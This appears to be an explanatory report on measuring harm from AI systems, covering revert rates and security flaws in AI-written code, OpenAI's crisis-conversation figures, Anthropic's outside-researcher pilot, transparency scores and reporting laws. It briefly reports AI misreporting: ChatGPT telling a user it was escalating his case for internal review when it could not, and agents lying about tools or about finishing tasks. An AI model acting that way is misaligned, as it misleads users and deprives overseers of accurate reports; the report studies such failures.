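Developers revert a change when they notice a problem quickly and can undo it without disturbing later work. After three months, other code may depend on the faulty login check, so they would probably fix the line instead. They also revert changes that work, for example when a launch is postponed. They don't revert a change because of a fault they haven't noticed, and they could notice fewer faults if review is less thorough.

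The figures also vary greatly depending on how they are counted. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed pull requests in public projects for 90 days after merge. The revert rate was 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, while the rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. Khosravani and Mockus found much lower rates for single commits, 1.1% for Claude Code and 1.6% for humans in the same projects.

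Part of the gap may come from how Kraishan identified reverts. Kraishan searched for commits that changed the pull request's most-changed file and had revert-style messages. In a frequently edited file, such a commit could have undone somebody else's work. The search would also miss cases where a developer rewrote the faulty code without describing the change as a revert.

The data from He and colleagues have a different limitation, because they cover whether a pull request was itself a revert, not whether someone later reverted it. AI-labelled pull requests were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this may only be because people seldom ask an AI to revert changes. It doesn't show that AI-written changes needed undoing less often.

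### Security flaws traced to AI-written code

Published security flaws are better evidence of harm, because someone has confirmed the fault and usually described how an attacker could use it. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts published flaws traced to AI tools. Its software starts from a public advisory, finds the commit that fixed the flaw, and uses *blame* to find the commits that may have introduced it. It then checks these commits for AI labels and uses a language model to assess whether each labelled commit caused the flaw.

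Between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, the project found 78 such flaws, 43 of them rated high or critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. The researchers think the true number is five to ten times higher.

In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech team calls the count of 78 a lower bound, not a ratio. Dividing it by the 46,831 advisories scanned gives 0.17%, but that is not the share of flaws caused by AI, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix that the software could trace and many AI-written commits have no label. Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI assistant program whose own code seems to be largely AI-written. It had more than 300 advisories, but the team could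 confirm AI involvement in only about 20 because most of the traces were gone.

The monthly rise is also hard to interpret because more AI-written code, more consistent labelling and more people looking for flaws would all increase the count. The search for flaws has since intensified. According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Any count of AI-linked flaws from this period will partly reflect how hard people and AI models were looking.

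*Agents on the Patch Path* notes that AI tools also write security fixes. Advisories often cite the commit that fixed a flaw rather than the one that introduced it, so an analyst who just searched cited commits for AI labels would count some AI-written fixes as defects.

### When AI-written code is blamed for an outage

The cause of an outage can be easier to identify than the cause of a patient's illness. Companies usually log when each change goes live, so engineers can undo the suspect change and see whether the service recovers. They can then run the suspect version on a test system to see whether the failure returns. If it does, the evidence comes close to the "certain" category used when judging whether a drug caused a patient's illness.

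Even so, the test shows only that the change caused the outage. A human developer might have made the same mistake, and the company's review and testing also failed to catch it. To judge whether AI-written changes cause more outages than other changes, the company would need to count both kinds of change and the outages that followed each.

### Task, reviewer and skill

Such a comparison can still mislead if AI and people do different work. An agent that is worse than human developers at both simple and hard tasks can look better overall if it mostly gets simple ones.

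| | Defects in simple tasks | Defects in hard tasks | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 12 of 800 (1.5%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 2.4% |
| Humans | 2 of 200 (1%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 4.2% |

The agent's overall rate is much lower, although it would produce more defects if given the humans' tasks. Kraishan suggests that people may give agents limited, well-specified jobs, which could help explain Codex's low revert rate.

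The kind of task varies even within a single product. Khosravani and Mockus classified Devin's work by its descriptions and found that 45% of its pull requests added features, compared with 21% of its direct commits. Pull requests also differ in size. In Kraishan's data, the median was 495 changed lines for Claude Code and 52 for humans. Claude Code's pull requests were about twice as likely to contain a suspicious security pattern, but they also had far more lines in which one could appear.

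Reviewers affect how many defects remain in code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. If more defects went undetected in those projects, less frequent review could be part of the reason.

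Whether to adjust for how carefully code was reviewed depends on the question. An AI company comparing models should compare code that received equally careful review. An employer measuring how adopting AI affected its product should include the effect of lighter review if AI's extra output led to that lighter review. He et al.'s comparison of coworkers can't measure that effect well, because automated review spread to everyone's code at about the same time.

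Developers' skill can distort the result in either direction. Early adopters at the company were already producing far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI, so comparing users with non-users would have attributed some of the developers' own ability to the tools. Comparing each developer with their own past avoids this problem, but developers may still give the AI only the work they expect it to do well. A company could address that by randomly choosing which suitable tasks go to the agent, reviewing all the results the same way, and counting the faults in each group over the following year.

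## What AI companies publish and what outsiders can check

Outsiders who want to know whether an AI company's chatbot harms people usually have neither the logs nor the outcome records, so they depend on what the company publishes. A software firm, by contrast, can compare AI-written and human-written code because it has both the agent's sessions and the fault reports.

Companies mostly publish usage counts, the data furthest from real-world outcomes. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping (Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026)). The low average still allows for many very heavy users, since 2% of a million teenagers is 20,000. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, adds that teenagers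 paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations that showed a break reminder. OpenAI offers this as evidence that its measures work, but many of those users would have stopped then anyway, so the figure needs a comparison with similar conversations that had no reminder.

Rates of risky conversations, such as those in the disempowerment study, come closer to measuring outcomes. Users' own accounts can come closer still, because people can describe what happened after they closed the chat. OpenAI and MIT collected such accounts through surveys. Anthropic interviews users and tells them that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and that it may share study data with outside researchers.

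Companies have published very little that links conversations to outside records. OpenAI joined ChatGPT accounts to data on jobs and education, but these data described the users, not what happened to them later. OpenAI staff also helped analyse the first trial at Penda Health, which did follow patients but tested a tool for clinicians.

The table gives examples from five large companies. The Google and Meta entries come from the 2025 review by Pratt and Tanjaya.

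| Company | What it has published or set up | Type of evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Crisis rates (October 2025) and a report on teenagers (October 2026) | Rates of risky conversations, usage counts | What happened to the people counted |
| Anthropic | Data from a pilot with outside researchers (August 2026) | Shares of conversations of each kind | Outcome records, and any data on business customers |
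| Google | Transparency reports, some of which EU law requires | Incidents and policy violations | What happened to people who acted on Gemini's answers |
| Microsoft | Bing Copilot logs, which Hicke and Tomlinson studied in 2026 | Usage patterns | Whether the answers helped or harmed anyone |
| Meta | A form for reporting bad output from its Llama models | Individual complaints | Logs from the copies of Llama that other people run |

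### OpenAI's crisis rates

The best-known figures on risky conversations come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

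One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the rates had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A weekly rate isn't enough to calculate how many different people that means over a year. The total could be anywhere from 1.35 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 70 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing a yearly rate.

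OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly change such low rates, and that some of its flags are false alarms. The post doesn't give the share of flags that are correct or the share of real cases the system finds, and outsiders need both to correct the rates.

The same post reports that, in recent traffic, ChatGPT replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines had become 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common in those showing emotional reliance. The post gives only these relative changes, not the starting rates. A 65% fall could take the failure rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many people with a bad reply.

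OpenAI gives absolute scores for its test conversations. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new GPT-5 met the guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Because the cases were hard, the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that the guidelines leave room for dispute.

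Two later OpenAI updates give no new crisis rates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% after the update. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

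An outsider therefore can't tell from these updates whether crisis conversations have become more or less common since October 2025. Even a new figure might not show this, because OpenAI has warned that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. The company could solve this problem by applying the old and new methods to the same week of conversations and publishing both results.

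### Testing a chatbot from outside

People without access to logs can still test a chatbot by opening an account. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent account received an alert (Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*). The chatbot did refuse explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised.

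OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests had probably ended too soon. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only on accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations.

The test is good evidence that alerts can fail on new accounts. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, that failure matters, because a teenager in crisis might write to ChatGPT in those first hours. But the test can't show how often alerts fail for real families, most of whom presumably linked their accounts long ago. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists figures that would help: the number of linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system misses a conversation it should have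 flagged. OpenAI could work out the first two from its own records. To estimate the third, someone would have to review a sample of conversations that caused no alert.

Outsiders can also study logs that users give them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. So the tools could detect the problem, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

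When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, the chatbot told him it was escalating the conversation for internal review, which it could not do. A user in that position may believe they have reported a harm when they haven't, and a company that counted only the reports it received would miss that harm. Reports that do arrive may also wait to be read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

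### Public chats as a substitute for private logs

Test accounts show how a chatbot answers prompts that testers invent. To estimate how often it misbehaves with ordinary users, researchers need realistic conversations, and the largest public collections are several years old. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether one of these collections, WildChat, is good enough for such estimates, and published the results on OpenAI's alignment blog in June 2026 (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

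Researchers took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, removed the last reply in each and had five newer OpenAI models write replacements. One of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, also checked all the replacements for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, such as encouraging emotional reliance or inventing facts. The researchers then compared the rates of these behaviours with estimates from at least about 200,000 private ChatGPT conversations per model.

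For three recent models, predictions from the public data differed from the private rates by a factor of about three on average. If 30 in 100,000 real replies were bad, a typical estimate might be 10 or 90. Across all five models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. Outsiders can use such estimates to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check a company's claim that an update had halved a problem.

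The method also found a fault that didn't exist when people wrote the WildChat messages. GPT-5.1 Thinking was using its web search tool as a calculator, and it did this about as often with the old conversations as with real users. When the judge couldn't see the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either, the average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold.

Prediction errors for six kinds of behaviour that mostly concern agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task, were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. WildChat contains few conversations of this kind, and about two thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two messages from the user. WildChat would therefore be a poor guide to coding agents, or to delusions that develop over months. Replacing only the last reply has a similar limitation, because the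 new model never influences what the user writes next.

Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors only because OpenAI has the private logs. As people's use of ChatGPT changes, the errors may grow, and outsiders won't know unless OpenAI repeats the comparison. The same judge rated both the public and private conversations, so if it wrongly treats some bad medical advice as safe, the two rates could agree and both be too low.

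### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study its private logs without reading them. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

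Each group wrote questions for Anthropic Insights, such as "What task is the user working on?", and the tool has Claude answer them for every conversation in a sample. For questions with fixed answers, the tool counts each answer. For open questions, it clusters similar answers, and Claude names and describes each cluster. Researchers receive the descriptions and counts, except for clusters below a minimum size.

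The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the results with the conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the ordinary Claude chatbot, while METR studied Claude Code. All the conversations came from consumer accounts, so the pilot excluded Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers (Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026)). It would therefore have missed any harm caused by another firm's product built on Claude.

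Stanford found that in more than half of conversations, people handed over consequential work, defined as work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Oxford's early results suggest that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. To estimate the time saved, METR had Claude guess how long each task would have taken without AI, then checked this kind of guess against known times from an earlier study of developers.

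#### How independent the researchers were

The contracts allowed Anthropic to review results only for user privacy, confidential information, details that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that made the company look bad. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups described its method but had no control over their conclusions.

Anthropic still picked groups it already knew, paid for the runs and made the final decision on which results to release. It edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study, covering 3% to 4.3% of conversations, and told the researchers why. The removed material described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Withholding it is sensible, but it means outsiders know least about a kind of misuse that could be especially harmful.

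To test the privacy protections, Anthropic also gave the released categories to a team at Imperial College London and asked them to identify users, with two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. The team couldn't identify any users, but they linked one category to a popular open-source project because Claude's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

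A higher minimum will also hide more of the rare harms. At the rate reported in the disempowerment study, a sample of 250,000 would contain only about 190 conversations with severe potential for reality distortion, so a breakdown by topic might omit most of them.

#### Categories that misled the researchers

A badly worded question can produce a convincing but false category, and nobody can open the conversations to check. Anthropic's own teams deal with this by rewriting their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Their trial runs on WildChat helped less than expected, since some questions that had worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted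 them.

Questions about harm are particularly prone to this. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will report a fault in every one. The instructions for naming categories also favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a correct answer given without hedging can end up under "overconfidence". In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their category, but it covered only questions about topics. Anthropic hadn't validated questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which are the subject of Oxford's study.

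Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how common a harm is with fixed-answer questions, not with these categories. A researcher could ask whether each conversation concerns chest pain and, if so, whether Claude advised urgent care, rest or neither. The answers would give a useful rate of bad advice if someone had tested the classifier on conversations they could read.

The released data would not show who reached hospital late, because the pilot did not link conversations to outcome records. Researchers could not add those records afterwards, because Anthropic's privacy standard requires that nobody can match the released data to information about the same person held elsewhere. To study outcomes, Anthropic would have to match the data before removing the individual records, for example in a secure research environment. This would also take far more staff time, and Anthropic already describes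 the pilot as slow and expensive to run.

### What the transparency index found

Anthropic's pilot is unusual. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose, from training data to the effects of their models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. The index didn't score Microsoft.

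Part of the fall may reflect tougher criteria, since the 2025 index added new indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised the standard for several others. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to publish. Meta's score fell by 29 points, or about half.

AI companies disclosed less about how people use their models, and what effect this has, than about most other topics. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" about both. Companies that sell mainly to businesses generally scored higher on transparency than those that serve consumers, perhaps because business customers, unlike people using a free chatbot, can demand information before they sign a contract.

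The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't show that a company's AI is safe or that the company knows whether it is. A company can fully describe its methods without ever having tracked what happens to its users.

A 2026 Partnership on AI review of 13 providers reached a similar conclusion about harm. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review found that more is known than ever about usage and possible effects on jobs, but not about how common harms are. The Partnership on AI notes that providers do report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

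### What the law requires

Three laws could produce some of the missing information, but none requires a company to link conversations to outcomes.

| Law | What it requires | Start date | Main gap for studying harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 | The company has to learn of the incident |
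| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines must give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | October 2025 for access to non-public data | A chatbot is covered only if it is, or is part of, a designated service |
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | Operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services | July 2027 for the first reports | A referral isn't an outcome |

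The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health to which an AI system led "directly or indirectly". That could cover a man who stayed at home with a heart attack because a chatbot advised rest, but the company would probably never hear about him unless his family complained or sued. The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as some medical and hiring tools. A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in most cases within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Like reports of suspected drug side effects, reports under either duty would not show how many people had used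 the system, so they could not be used on their own to calculate a rate of harm.

The Digital Services Act can give researchers data that a company hasn't chosen to publish. This access is limited to services that the European Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must show that they can protect the data. Even with access to a chatbot's logs, they would need a legal way to get hospital or bank records.

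Since January 2026, California law has required chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators will also have to send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish the data. The reports must include the number of crisis referrals but not the number of users, so the same figure could come from a small service with a high referral rate or a large one with a low rate. A rise in referrals could reflect more users, more distress or better detection by the chatbot. The reports can't contain personal information, which protects users but prevents outsiders from using the reports to check whether anyone contacted the crisis line.

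### Why companies hold back

Privacy is companies' most persuasive reason for withholding data, since publishing transcripts or individual records could expose people who never agreed to it. It is a weaker reason for withholding totals. Anthropic published its pilot data, and the team at Imperial couldn't identify anyone from it. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that companies publish aggregated figures on incidents, usage and feedback, and build tools that let users consent to research on their data.

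Companies also withhold data to protect trade secrets. Detailed usage data could help a competitor decide which products to build, and details of a safety filter could help people evade it. But the share of medical conversations that contain dangerous advice reveals little about how a company trains its models. Publishing that figure could embarrass a company if its competitors published nothing, which is an argument for requiring all of them to report it, using the same definition. A workshop described in the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* called for clearer categories of harm and more standardised measurement.

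Liability may be the hardest obstacle for linked studies. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had coordinated mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. If the company linked its logs to hospital records and found more psychiatric admissions among heavy users, the plaintiffs' lawyers would want to see the study, which gives the company a reason not to run it. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest legal "safe harbors" to encourage data sharing with researchers. These could protect companies from being penalised for sharing data in good faith, but they would be bad for the public if they also protected companies from claims over the harm itself.

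Other disclosures may be missing because no one inside the company pushes for them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reports interviews on why developers publish so little about matters only they can document, such as where their data comes from and the work of content moderators. It explains that developers often give these disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. Linked studies of harm would rarely help sell a chatbot, so companies may not run many until a regulator or a large customer asks for them.
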